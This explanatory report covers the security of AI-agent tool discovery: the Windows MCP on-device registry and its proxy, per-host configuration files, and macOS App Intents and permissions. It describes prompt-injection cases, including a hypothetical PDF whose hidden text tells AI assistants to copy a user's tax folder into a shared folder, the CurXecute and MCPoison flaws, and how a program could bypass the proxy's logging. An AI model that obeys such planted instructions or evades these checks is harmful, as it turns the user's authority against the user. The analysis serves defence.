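# Security of agent tool discovery and registries in desktop operating systems

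## Why agents need a list of tools, and what is at risk

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. To do anything on a personal computer, such as finding a file or changing a setting, it needs tools, which are named operations, each with a text description and a definition of the inputs it takes. Tool discovery is how an agent finds out which tools exist. A tool registry is a list, kept by the operating system or by an application, of the programs that offer them. On Windows, these programs use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A program that offers tools over MCP is called an MCP server. Microsoft is building a registry of MCP servers into Windows, called the on-device registry (ODR). The registry's security depends on who can add a server, which agents can call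 the server's tools, and whose permissions the tools run with.

### One task, from request to moved file

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to sort several hundred files in a Downloads folder into subfolders by type and year. The assistant is the host, the application the user works with, which contains the agent and connects to MCP servers. The model inside it produces text and cannot move a file itself, so the host looks in the registry for a server that can. On a Windows PC with the preview features switched on, it would find one for File Explorer. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) introduced this server as part of Windows, along with another that changes system settings. Microsoft calls packaged servers of this kind agent connectors.

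The host connects to the File Explorer server and requests its tools. The server returns a set of entries, one of which might describe a tool that moves a file from one path to another. The host gives these descriptions to the model together with the user's request, and the model writes a call that names the tool, the file and the destination. The host forwards the call, and the server moves the file and returns a short result, which the model uses to choose the next call. This repeats until the folder is tidy. On Windows the traffic also passes through the MCP proxy, a component between host and server that checks and logs it. Under the standard policy, Windows prompts the user for consent the first time an agent requests access to files.

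The registry lists servers, and each server supplies its own list of tools. A user who has approved a server may never have looked at its tools.

Hosts can work without a system registry, and many people tell each host about each server by hand, usually in a configuration file. With a shared list, the maker of a server registers it once and every compatible host can find it. DevClass' *MCP will be built into Windows to make an ‘agentic OS’* compares the plan to COM, the older Windows system through which programs automate one another. COM was useful in much the same way, but attackers widely abused two technologies built on it, ActiveX in Internet Explorer and OLE Automation in Office. A shared list also gives a malicious server wider reach, because the server is offered to every agent that consults the registry instead of only to the host whose configuration file lists it.

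### The three basic messages of MCP

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a format in which each request has a method name, parameters and an ID, and the response repeats the ID. The Model Context Protocol documentation (2026) describes two ways to send these messages. The host typically starts a local server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it over the server's standard input and output. A remote server receives messages over HTTP.

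Up to and including the November 2025 version of the protocol, a client (the part of the host that holds the connection to one server) opened a session with an `initialize` message declaring what it supported, and the server replied with its own capabilities. The version of 28 July 2026 drops this exchange. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client can still get a server's capabilities in advance by sending `server/discover`, an optional request that all servers must support. New clients fall back to `initialize` when they connect to an older server, according to MCP Playground, so both forms will probably coexist on desktops for some time.

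The client supplies its own name in these messages, and the protocol's documentation describes the name field as an aid to debugging and compatibility. A hostile program could supply the name of a well-known assistant, so an operating system that gives different agents different permissions must identify the caller some other way.

The server then answers `tools/list` with an array that has an entry for each tool. Each entry contains a unique name, an optional title for people to read, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema for its inputs. The host collects the entries from all its connected servers and makes them available to the model. The model reads the descriptions, which third parties wrote, to decide what to do. The list can change while the host is running. A host can subscribe to notices of changes, but the protocol does not guarantee that every notice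 arrives.

The third message, `tools/call`, contains the exact name of a tool and arguments that fit its schema. The server runs the operation and returns content, often plain text, which the host feeds back to the model. In the sorting job, the other two messages only prepare for this one, which moves a file.

None of the three messages determines whether a call should happen. MCP's designers intend tools to be "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing each one. The Model Context Protocol specification of tools says that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, which in technical standards is a strong recommendation but not a requirement. The November 2025 edition of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, and it asks implementers to build consent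 and access control into their own applications. If a host's developer skips that work, only the operating system is left to do it.

### Whose authority a program holds

Desktop operating systems developed around the user account, an identity with rights to particular files and settings. When someone logs on, Windows opens a session, which holds the programs, windows and clipboard for that logon. It also creates an access token, a record of the account and its groups. Each program the user starts normally runs as a process with a copy of that token. When the process tries to open a file, Windows compares the token with the file's list of permitted accounts and allows or refuses the request.

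The check depends on the user's account, and ordinarily not on which program requests access or why. A photo editor can read a user's tax returns because the user can. Windows withholds some administrative rights until the user approves them, but a program needs no such approval to read the user's own documents or many of the saved passwords and login tokens on the machine. This design made sense when a program did roughly what its maker wrote and what its user clicked. An agent, however, chooses its actions at run time, partly based on text it has just read.

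By default, the operating system treats agents like any other program. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) observes that an agent usually runs with the privileges of the user who started it. In its example, a coding agent that only has to read a server's configuration could change production settings because of a planning mistake or a malicious instruction. A local MCP server that a host starts in the ordinary way also inherits the host's privileges. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends that hosts warn users of this and run servers in a sandbox with minimal rights. In the sorting job, the agent needs only one folder, but without further limits both it and the server could reach everything the user can. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) warns that without isolation, a compromised agent can affect the whole user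 session or system.

To treat programs differently, the system needs a dependable way to tell them apart. A file name isn't enough, because anyone can call a program `assistant.exe`. Windows has package identity, a name tied to an installed, signed app package, so that permissions can attach to the package as well as to the account. Many traditional desktop programs have no package identity. Under the standard policy in Microsoft's November 2025 plan, the registry returns only agents and connectors that have one. But a signed, packaged program can still run with all of its user's rights unless the system also contains it by enforcing limits on the files, network and other resources its process can use.

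### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose a backup service can read every file on a Windows computer and will copy any file to any folder on request. A program with no access to the payroll file asks the service to copy that file into a public folder. The service has permission to read the file, so the copy succeeds, and the program now has data it could not have opened itself. Windows enforced every permission correctly, but the service used its own authority without checking the requester's.

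MCP servers naturally act as deputies, but a call doesn't show which agent really sent it or whether the idea came from the user or from something the agent read. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* traces the deputy problem to missing context, saying that a request reaches the server without any inherent record of which user initiated it. That claim is too strong for remote servers that check a login token, since the token can identify the user. On a personal computer, the user is also usually obvious.

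MCP's security guidance describes a version of the attack that exploits a user's earlier consent. A go-between server connects many clients to an outside service but uses the same fixed ID for all of them. A user approves access once, and the service stores a cookie in the user's browser recording that approval. An attacker then registers a new client with the go-between and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the login code goes to the attacker's address. The remedy is to record approval separately for each client. A desktop registry faces the same problem, because a user who lets one assistant use a file server has not agreed to let every other program use it.

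Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them. Microsoft calls this cross-prompt injection, or XPIA. Suppose a PDF in the Downloads folder contains an instruction in white text for AI assistants to copy the user's tax folder into a shared folder before they continue. The agent opens the PDF to identify the type of document. The model receives the user's request and the hidden instruction as text in the same context, and it may act on both. If it does, the agent becomes a confused deputy, using its own rights on the computer to carry out the instruction of the PDF's author, who has no rights there.

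The two problems call for different defences. A server can prevent the backup example by refusing callers that lack permission. Stricter identity checks would not help in the PDF example, because the caller is the right agent, running for the right user, with a tool the user has approved. The remaining defences are to limit what the agent can reach or to have a person review the call.

### Who has to trust whom

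Six parties have a part in even a small job like this one.

| Party | What it controls | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, and consent to servers and files | The host and servers behaving as their names and prompts suggest |
| Administrator | Company policy on which features and servers may run | Windows enforcing the policy and recording what happened |
| Host maker | Which tools the model sees, and when the host asks for confirmation | Descriptions and results from servers that other people wrote |
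| Server maker | The tools' code and their descriptions | Calls that reflect what the user wants |
| Operating system vendor | The registry, the accounts and the permission checks | Signing certificates, and publishers' honest declarations |
| Attacker | A document, web page, server or program that reaches the computer | Another party trusting it too readily |

The user relies on the most people and usually knows the least about them. Microsoft makes both the operating system and the built-in File Explorer server, so a user of that server has one fewer company to judge than a user of a third-party server. Microsoft's rules for the registry require signatures from a trusted source, which help establish who published the code and whether anyone has altered it since. The signatures don't show that a tool's description is truthful or that its code handles hostile input safely. The agent will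 also read files in the Downloads folder, and the signatures don't cover the people who wrote them.

Microsoft argued in November 2025 that middleware and applications alone cannot deliver the security, consent and control that agents need, and that the operating system has to be involved. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an operating system. It is largely right about containment, since a process with the user's full authority can get around most restrictions that another ordinary program tries to place on it. There is less support in the argument for having the same company keep the list of tools. An operating system can restrict agents without having a system registry, and Microsoft has separated the two in its own releases.

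### Where the Windows features stand

Microsoft announced built-in MCP support on 19 May 2025, during its Build developer conference. The plan included a local registry, built-in servers for functions such as the file system, and security promises. On 18 November 2025, Microsoft announced the public preview of the registry and two built-in connectors. Testers in the Dev and Beta channels of the Windows Insider programme received the software in a build announced on 5 December (Microsoft, *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7344*, 2025). In the preview, the agent features stay off until the user turns on a setting called "Experimental agentic features".

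Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) followed in 2026 and went from preview to release faster. MXC is a layer that runs agents or their generated code under a declared policy for file and network access. Claessens (2026), in *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, dates the preview to June and the stable release to October. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, confirms that MXC is generally available on Windows 11 and says that OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot are among the agents that support it, and that Anthropic's Claude Code will follow. MXC also works on macOS and Linux, so it does not depend on the Windows registry.

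The registry still appears to be a preview. In March 2026, a user asked on Microsoft's support forum why `odr.exe`, the registry's command-line program, was missing from a PC (Arrieta Dominguez, *Why on demand agentic registry is unable*, 2026). A forum moderator replied that it came only with Insider builds and had not reached the public version of Windows. Microsoft's undated documentation for the registry also includes a notice that prerelease products may change substantially before commercial release.

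No announcement establishes that the registry is a finished part of Windows 11 26H2, the current annual update, so it is safer to assume when deploying it that its rules and defaults may still change. *Microsoft Kicks Off Windows 11 26H2's Phased Release* (Foley, 2026) gives 29 September as the start of the release and lists new sign-in protections, search changes and AI actions in File Explorer among its contents. It does not mention the registry, but its list is not complete. The version number is a poor guide to whether a PC has the registry, because 26H2 is a small package that switches features on and shares a servicing branch with versions 24H2 and 25H2, according to *Windows 11 26H2 Hits Release Preview Alongside New Autopilot Device Trust Feature* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). Running `odr.exe` will show whether a particular PC has the program, though its presence would not mean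 that Microsoft has finished testing it.

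## How a tool enters the Windows registry and how an agent finds it

The File Explorer server from the sorting example comes with Windows. Other developers have to register their servers before agents can find them through the on-device registry. Microsoft offers several ways to register a server, which give Windows very different evidence about who published it.

### Registration routes

| Route | What Windows learns about the publisher | In the registry by default |
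|---|---|---|
| App package | A signing certificate and a package identity | Yes |
| Package with external location | The same, but the signature doesn't cover the program's own files | Yes |
| Unpackaged MCP bundle | Only the publisher's own claims | No |
| Remote server added by address | A web address | Yes |
| Local manifest added with `odr.exe` | Only the publisher's own claims | Probably not |

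Microsoft recommends packaging a server that runs on the PC as MSIX, the Windows format for signed, installable apps. According to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server from an app with package identity*, the developer writes `manifest.json`, which describes the server, and adds an entry to the package's own manifest, `AppxManifest.xml`. The entry declares an app extension, a label that lets Windows find every package offering the same kind of feature. The label for MCP servers is `com.microsoft.windows.ai.mcpServer`. Windows registers the server when the user installs the app and unregisters it when the user uninstalls the app.

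A production release needs a certificate from an authority in the Microsoft Trusted Root Program, which determines the certificate authorities that Windows trusts by default. The authority that issues the certificate checks the publisher's identity to some degree. For development, Visual Studio creates a test certificate in a few clicks, without any outside check. Windows normally refuses to install a package signed with a test certificate unless someone has set the PC to trust that certificate.

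A program distributed as an `.exe` file or in the older MSI installer format can get a package identity without moving to MSIX. Its developer builds a small signed package that refers to the program's existing folder, a method Microsoft calls packaging with external location. Registration then works as it does for a full app package. But the program's files stay outside the package, so the signature covers the declaration and not the code that runs. An attacker who can write to that folder could probably replace the server without invalidating the package's signature.

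An MCP bundle is a `.mcpb` archive that contains a server and its `manifest.json`. Developers can distribute it alone or have an app's installer run it. Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* warns that bundled servers don't work in the contained session Windows uses for registered servers, so agents can't reach them through the registry unless the user turns on "Reduce protections for agent connectors", a setting Microsoft intends for testing. A developer could easily miss this restriction, because the November 2025 announcement presented MSIX and bundles as alternative ways to package a connector.

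A remote server runs on someone else's computer, so there is no package to install. The command `odr.exe mcp add --uri`, followed by the server's address, registers it. If the address begins with `https`, the site's certificate ties the connection to a domain name, but Windows gets no publisher's signature on the server's code. Microsoft's rule is that the registry returns only packaged, signed and contained connectors, but the registry also lists remote servers, so in practice the rule can apply only to local ones.

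Developers who want finer control over a local registration can pass the same `add` command the path of a `manifest.json` file. The file alone doesn't verify who wrote it. A contained server must have a package identity, so a server added from only a manifest file is probably excluded in the same way as an unpackaged bundle. Microsoft's instructions for manual registration list only a minimum Windows build as a prerequisite and don't mention administrator rights. If Windows doesn't require those rights, any program running as the user could add a remote server.

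In *Getting Started with MCP on Windows*, a developer tried this with a documentation server for Uno Platform, a toolkit for building apps. The server then appeared in Settings as a connector available to the only agent listed, the Terminal window the developer was using. Removing the server was harder because `odr.exe mcp remove` needs an ID that neither `add` nor `list` had printed. The developer found the ID, `uno-docs-mcp-1.2.3`, by trying to register the same server again. It looks like a name and version number that Windows got from the server. Uninstalling an app removes its server's registration, but a server registered by remote address has no app to uninstall, so the address could stay in the registry after its owner lets the domain lapse and someone else buys it.

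### The File Explorer manifest, field by field

Origin reverse-engineered `odr.exe` and its libraries. Its *ODR* (2026) reproduces the File Explorer server's registered manifest from the preview. The manifest's main fields are as follows.

| Field | Value for File Explorer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `manifest_version` | 0.3 | Version of the manifest format |
| `name` | `file-mcp-server` | Name for software |
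| `display_name` | File Explorer | Name for people |
| `version` | 1.1.0 | Version of the server |
| `description` | One sentence about organising files | Summary of the server |
| `author` | Microsoft Windows, with a web address | Publisher's name, as the publisher gives it |
| `server.type` | `binary` | Kind of program |
| `server.entry_point` | `shellhost.exe`, in the Windows system folder | Program that contains the server |
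| `server.mcp_config` | `odr.exe` and three arguments | Command that a host runs |
| `tools_generated` | `false` | Whether the server creates more tools while running |
| `package_family_name` | `MicrosoftWindows.Client.Core_cw5n1h2txyewy` | Identity of the installed package |
| `static_responses` | The full tool list | Advance copy of the server's answers |

The entry also contains an icon, a licence and the location of translated text. For a contained server, Microsoft requires only the format version, name, server version, description, author, server details and static tool list. The server must be an `.exe` program.

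Most of this is text that the publisher chose. Microsoft's sample manifest, for example, gives the author as "Microsoft", and a developer could copy the sample, leave that line in place, and sign the package with another company's certificate. The `package_family_name` field is more dependable because the registry always generates it and ignores any value the publisher supplies. It combines the package's name with a short code that Windows derives from the publisher's name in the signing certificate. To show users where a server came from, a host should therefore use the package identity instead of the author field.

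The first tool in the static list is `get_file_details`, whose input schema requires a file path as text. Microsoft documents 11 tools for this server and labels six of them destructive, meaning they change what is on the disk. The six destructive tools create folders and text files, move files, edit text, and pack or unpack zip archives. The other five search for files, list folders, and read a file's details or contents, including the text of Office and PDF documents. No tool deletes files, although `edit_text_file` could presumably delete text within one.

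The sorting job needs little more than `search_files`, `create_directory` and `move_file`. A host that connects to the server to get these tools also receives the ones that read and edit documents.

### The static tool list and the live answer

The `static_responses` field holds advance copies of the server's responses to two MCP requests, `initialize` and `tools/list`. Microsoft requires the copies to match what the server returns when it runs. The server may not add tools or change a description or schema while running, and a developer who updates the tools must update the manifest too. A server whose responses don't match the copies can no longer run in what Microsoft calls default mode.

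According to Microsoft, the list lets the registry check that a running server offers only the tools its publisher declared, and it lets hosts learn about tools without starting every server. Starting a server takes time and may bring up a consent prompt.

A host can get the static list directly from the registry. The File Explorer entry that Origin printed includes the tools with their descriptions and schemas, so a host could give them to the model before any server starts. Microsoft's sample host instead takes only the start command from the entry, connects, and sends `tools/list` as it would to any MCP server.

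That request goes to the MCP proxy, but public evidence doesn't show which list the proxy returns. It could return the stored copy, or it could compare that copy with the server's live answer and forward the live answer. The matching rule implies that Windows obtains a live answer at some point. Origin's researchers found a check that `static_responses` is present and valid, but they didn't report a check that it matches the running server's answer.

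With an honest server, the model gets the same description whether the proxy returns the stored copy or forwards the live answer. If a malicious server changes a description after registration, a proxy that returns the stored copy would keep the new text from the model, while one that forwards live answers protects the model only if its comparison catches the change. Until Microsoft documents which of these the proxy does, a host can itself compare the live answer with the static copy, though even an exact match wouldn't show that the description was true.

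Microsoft's sample manifests don't fully follow these rules. They set `listChanged` to `true`, which in MCP means the server can send notices when its tools change, but Windows forbids such changes. They also follow the June 2025 version of MCP and include a response to `initialize`, the opening message that the July 2026 version dropped. Microsoft will probably have to revise the format for servers that support only the newer version.

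Remote servers are a gap in this scheme. The remote entry in Origin's output has no tool list, so a host has to contact the server to learn which tools it offers and has no declared list to compare with the server's answer.

### How Windows replaces the start command

In Microsoft's sample manifest, the start command is the server's own program, `SampleMCPServer.McpServer.exe`, with no arguments. When Origin registered a version of the sample, Windows changed the command to `odr.exe` and added the arguments `mcp`, `--proxy` and an identifier made up of the package family name, the extension name and the server's name. The `entry_point` field still contained the name of the real program.

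A host that follows the registry entry starts `odr.exe` and exchanges MCP messages with it as it would with any local server. `odr.exe` identifies the host, checks whether the host may use the server, and then acts as a proxy, passing messages between the host and the server, which runs under a separate account. Because the proxy takes the place of the server, a host that can already launch local MCP servers needs no new connection code.

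The new command directs cooperative hosts to the proxy, but it doesn't stop a program from starting the server another way. Microsoft's testing instructions describe running a server's `.exe` file with MCP Inspector, a debugging tool. A program that did the same with an installed server would avoid the proxy's checks and logs. The server would normally run with that program's rights, so the program would gain no new access to the user's files. The user would still lose the containment and the logs. This may not work for every server. For example, Windows may have to start the File Explorer server's `shellhost.exe` in a particular way.

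The command also contains a file name without its full path. When a host runs it, Windows searches several folders for the program, and a malicious `odr.exe` in a folder searched earlier could run instead of the genuine one. A host can avoid this by starting the genuine program from its full path, which on Origin's test machine was inside `C:\Windows\SystemApps`.

The entry for a remote server gives the host a plain web address instead of an `odr.exe` command, so a host that connects directly to that address would bypass the proxy. Microsoft promised in its announcement that the proxy would handle all traffic between agents and registered connectors, including remote ones. Windows does seem to have a way to route remote traffic through the proxy, because Origin found a policy check for remote servers in the registry's code.

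### How programs list the servers

The `odr.exe` tool has commands to list, add, remove, configure and run MCP servers. Microsoft's reference places these commands under `odr mcp`, but some of its other pages use the shorter form `odr.exe list`. *Getting Started with MCP on Windows* found that even when the program is present on a PC, it stops with an error about a missing symbol until the user turns on the experimental agent features. The error doesn't mention that setting.

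The command `odr mcp list` prints the servers as JSON. Each entry has a name, a description and a version. A local server also has a `packages` section with the identifier that the proxy uses. Its full manifest is in a section called `_meta`. A remote server instead has a `remotes` section with its address, connection type and HTTP headers.

This layout has already changed during the preview. Microsoft's sample host looks for the start command in a `manifest` section at the top level of each entry, but in Origin's later output the manifest is several levels deeper, so the sample code wouldn't find the command. Developers who write hosts for the preview will probably need to revise this part of their code.

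According to Microsoft's documentation, a host will need a package identity to use the registry in the stable release. The preview doesn't enforce this, so an unpackaged program can also request the list of servers. Windows then filters the list according to policy and the user's consent, so a registered server may be hidden from the requesting program. Developers who run `odr.exe list`, the test Microsoft gives them, therefore can't conclude that a missing server is unregistered.

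Programs can also find MCP servers without `odr.exe`, through the general Windows programming interface for finding app extensions. Using only documented interfaces, Origin's researchers wrote a short program that opens the system's `AppExtensionCatalog` for `com.microsoft.windows.ai.mcpServer`, calls `FindAllAsync`, and prints the display name of each result. This method finds only servers that declare the extension in an app package, so it misses remote servers and unpackaged bundles.

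The program found 12 servers, while the `odr mcp list` output that Origin published contains only two, File Explorer and a remote test address. Origin doesn't explain the difference, but the researchers may have run the program and the command at different times, or the filter may have removed the rest. The catalogue query doesn't go through the registry's filter, so other programs on the PC can still find a server that is hidden from an agent's list. A program could also find the built-in servers by reading their manifest files, which Windows keeps in one folder.

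### The 11 built-in servers

One of the 12 servers was Origin's own test server. The other 11 came with Windows, although Microsoft had announced only two built-in connectors. Origin published the names of those 11 servers but not their tools, so the third column is inferred from the names, except for the File Explorer connector.

| Area | Servers | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Files | `FilesConnector`, `FilesAgentMcpServer`, `FileSearchMcpServer` | Find, read and organise files |
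| Apps | `AppInfoMcpServer`, `AppLaunchMcpServer` | Describe apps and open them |
| Windows on the screen | `WindowingMcpServer`, `WindowUnderstandingMcpServer` | Arrange windows and interpret what they show |
| System | `SystemInfoMcpServer`, `SettingsMcpServer`, `TroubleshootingMcpServer` | Report on the PC, change settings and diagnose faults |
| Accessibility | `MagnifierMcpServer` | Control the screen magnifier |

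`FilesConnector` is almost certainly the File Explorer server, because that server's manifest uses an icon file of the same name. If the other names accurately describe what their servers do, the built-in servers cover far more of the computer than files and settings. An agent with access to all of them could learn which apps are installed, read system details, and open programs. `WindowUnderstandingMcpServer` raises a privacy question because an open window can show an email or a bank balance that isn't in any of the user's folders.

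An administrator who judged the preview by the two announced connectors would have missed most of the servers installed with it. A server's listing in the catalogue doesn't mean that every agent can use it, and Microsoft may have built some of the servers for its own assistant or for features it hasn't released.

### What a listing reveals

The built-in servers show that a PC has Microsoft's agent components but reveal little about its user, because other PCs with the same build and features should have the same servers. Servers from other companies can reveal which apps the user has installed, and their version numbers could help an attacker find one with a known flaw. A remote entry can reveal the address of a company's private service. Some web services also put an access key in the address, and registering such an address would expose the key to every program allowed to read that entry.

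Much of this information isn't secret from other software on the PC, since a program running as the user can usually find out which apps are installed. The registry also describes what an agent could do with those apps, including the names of tools and the inputs they take. Those details would help an attacker write a prompt injection that asks for a real tool with valid inputs. The attacker wouldn't need the registry to learn the File Explorer server's tools, because Microsoft publishes them. An attacker who controls only a PDF can't run `odr.exe`, and would need to trick an agent into disclosing which other servers are available.

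### Servers outside the registry

A PC can have working Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers that never appear in the Windows registry, such as those in unpackaged bundles. Developers who follow the MCP bundle documentation test a bundle by double-clicking it, which installs it in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app. The app can then use the server without a registry entry.

Microsoft also sets up one of its own servers this way. The server for WinGet, the Windows package manager, comes with the Desktop App Installer package, but Microsoft tells users to enter the path of the server's `.exe` file in `mcp.json`, a configuration file for the code editor VS Code. The editor then starts the server directly, without `odr.exe`. None of the 12 names that Origin's program printed appears to be the WinGet server, so an administrator who checked only the registry would probably not know the server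 was in use.

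## Tool discovery on macOS, on Linux and through configuration files

Users set up most MCP servers the way they set up the WinGet server, by adding an entry to one host's configuration file. This method works on every desktop system, and agents on macOS and Linux depend on it heavily because neither system appears to have a shared list of MCP servers like the Windows registry. Both systems have older ways for programs to find out what other programs can do, and Apple is now letting an AI assistant use its own.

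### A configuration file for each host

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) compared four hosts: the code editors Cursor and Windsurf, the coding agent Cline, and Claude Desktop. Hosts like these typically keep their list of servers in a JSON file, which Cursor calls `mcp.json`. An entry for the sorting job might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "downloads": {
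      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
               "/Users/ana/Downloads"]
    }
  }
}
```

The host runs the program in `command` with the arguments in `args`. Here `npx` fetches a server from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and starts it. The `-y` argument skips npm's installation prompt. The last argument sets the folder the server may work in. The host then connects to the new process and requests a list of its tools. If someone edits the file later, the host has to restart its connections to get the new list, which it does when it restarts or detects the change.

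Only the server's own code restricts the server to the folder in the last argument. The server still runs with the user's rights and inherits the user's environment variables, as *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes. These variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include access keys for online services.

*My Credentials, Please* (2026) points out that the host's approval prompts don't limit which paths the server's process can access, and neither does running the server as a separate process. Suppose a user approves a call to a tool that converts documents. If the path in the call came from a hidden instruction, and the server doesn't check paths carefully, the tool could return the contents of a password file.

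Local servers are safer than remote ones in one respect, because other computers can't connect to them. By May 2026 the internet-scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 MCP endpoints open to the public internet, according to *Exposed by Design*, and many server implementations require no login.

### Who can change the file

A host's main configuration file is usually in the user's home folder, where any program running as the user can normally edit it. The file carries no publisher's signature, and adding an entry requires no administrator rights. Some hosts also read a configuration file from the user's open project folder. Programmers often share such folders through a shared code repository, so a colleague's edit can change which programs start on everyone's computer.

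Cursor had a flaw of this kind in 2025, which Check Point Research, a security company's research group, named MCPoison. An attacker could add a harmless server entry to a shared project, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor then ran the new command without warning each time the colleague opened the project, because it asked for approval only once per connection, as heise online's *MCPoison* explains.

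MCPoison affected Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier, and the attacker needed write access to the repository or to the configuration file on the victim's machine (GCVE, 2025). Someone with that access can often get code onto colleagues' computers anyway, for example by changing a build script, but MCPoison made this easier because the victim only had to open the project. Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released an update on 29 July, according to *MCPoison Vulnerability in Cursor IDE Allows MCP Trust Bypass* (Apostol, 2025).

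The agent may also be able to write the file. On 1 August 2025, AIM Security, another research group, disclosed a flaw called CurXecute. Text that Cursor's agent read from an outside source could lead it to create a configuration file, and Cursor then ran the command in that file without the user's approval. Tenable, a security company, lists severity scores of 8.5 out of 10 for CurXecute and 7.2 for MCPoison. CurXecute's score may be higher because the attacker needed no access to the repository.

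A host can prevent the MCPoison attack by tying each approval to the exact text of the entry and asking again when the text changes. This wouldn't catch a change in the code that the entry fetches. The example above doesn't specify a version of its package, so a user who approves it also approves future versions.

### How Mac apps declare their actions

Apple's App Intents framework, available on the Mac since macOS 13, lets developers expose an app's actions to the system. A developer writes each action as an app intent, with a title and parameters, and can describe the app's data, such as songs or notes, as app entities. Apple's *App Intents* explains that the compiler generates the information that system features such as Siri, Spotlight and Shortcuts use to find these actions. This information comes with the app, so the developer doesn't have to register the actions separately. Apps can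 also add their entities to Spotlight's index, so the system can find a particular note as well as the action that opens it.

This information exists before the app runs, like the static tool list in a Windows manifest. The compiler derives it from the code, so the declared inputs should match the real ones. The developer still writes the titles and descriptions, as on Windows.

The main agent that uses the list is Siri AI, an assistant that Apple released in beta in September 2026. At first it could use only actions that fitted Apple's predefined forms for areas such as calendars and messages. On 3 November Apple began a developer preview in the macOS 27.3 beta that lets any app offer its own actions (Tsai, 2026, *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*). Developers must mark an intent as a tool before Siri AI can call it. *Notes from Apple’s Siri AI Labs* (Voorhees, 2026) compares the result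 to MCP and reports a limit of 40 tools per app. Developers will be able to release apps with these tools through the App Store in spring 2027.

Siri AI makes an app's custom tools available to the model only in certain situations, such as when the user names the app, has it on screen, or gets one of its entities in a search. This is according to *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26* (Gubarenko, 2026), a set of notes from a session where Apple's engineers answered developers' questions. Most apps' tools are therefore unavailable to the model at any given moment, which should limit what a hidden instruction can reach. It isn't clear whether an app's tools would also become available if only a document named the app.

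The tool runs in the app or in an extension, a small companion program that can start without opening the whole app. When a user asks the assistant to send a message, for instance, the messaging app sends it, and the assistant needs no direct access to the app's files. However, the app can become a confused deputy, as an MCP server can. Siri AI processes these requests on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI tasks. Parameter values and information about the tools therefore leave the Mac, and the tools don't work offline.

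Apps can also supply skills, which are written instructions for using several tools together. According to Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI’s Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*, Siri AI first gets each skill's name and description, then loads the full text when needed. A single skill can lead to up to 32 tool calls. Apple's engineers said that a skill doesn't guarantee the order of the calls or stop Siri AI from calling a tool directly, so a developer should put any check that must happen every time in the tool's code, rather than rely on a sentence in the skill such as "always ask before deleting".

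According to Apple's list of changes for 2026, developers can have the system ask the user to confirm a destructive or sensitive action on shared or public content. They must first add code that identifies who owns the content, so the protection varies from app to app.

Apple has added the new Siri AI abilities to many of its own apps, including Finder, the Mac's file manager. One of Apple's examples is archiving files that nobody has opened for over a year, which is close to the sorting job and needs no MCP server. Since version 26.3, Xcode, Apple's program for writing apps, has let outside coding agents call its functions through MCP. But there is no sign of a system-wide list of MCP servers, or of a documented way for other companies' agents to list and call every app's intents. Those agents can reach some intents indirectly, because a user can build a shortcut from an app's actions and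 another program can run that shortcut from the command line.

### What macOS permissions cover

Third-party agents on a Mac mostly work through local MCP servers, command-line tools and control of the screen. All of these come under Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), the part of macOS that records which apps may use private data and control other apps. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), TCC protects the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, among others, and applies its rules to each app and to command-line tools. An ordinary Windows program can read the user's documents without such permission.

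An app can get access to these folders in several ways. If the user picks a file in an open dialog, macOS treats the choice as permission for that file. If the app tries to open a protected folder by itself, macOS asks the user and adds the app to a list called Files & Folders. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) explains that users can't add an app to this list themselves. They can add it to a different list, Full Disk Access, which gives it access to nearly all of their protected data.

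Command-line tools have no windows of their own, so macOS applies the settings of the app that started them. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) describes this for tools started from Terminal, the Mac's command-line app. An MCP server that a host starts is a similar process, so macOS probably applies the host's permissions to it. If so, a user who lets Claude Desktop open the Downloads folder also gives that access to every local server in Claude Desktop's configuration file. A coding agent running in Terminal would likewise get any access that the user gave Terminal for another purpose.

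Two other permissions let an app control other apps. Automation lets one app operate another by sending it messages called Apple events, and macOS requests permission separately for each pair of apps. Accessibility lets a program read and operate other apps' windows, as a screen reader does. An agent can use it to click through an app that has no tools. In macOS 27.2, a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access" gives an app very broad powers of this kind, including sending email, recording the screen and monitoring the keyboard.

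Apple is changing these permissions because of AI agents. It announced tighter controls on Full Disk Access on 2 October 2026, as Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, reported. The second beta of macOS 27.3, in November, splits the broad switch in two. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, describes the new settings:

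- Accessibility is now meant for assistive software such as screen readers.
- System & App Protection Override is for other programs that control apps. The user can choose which apps the program may control.

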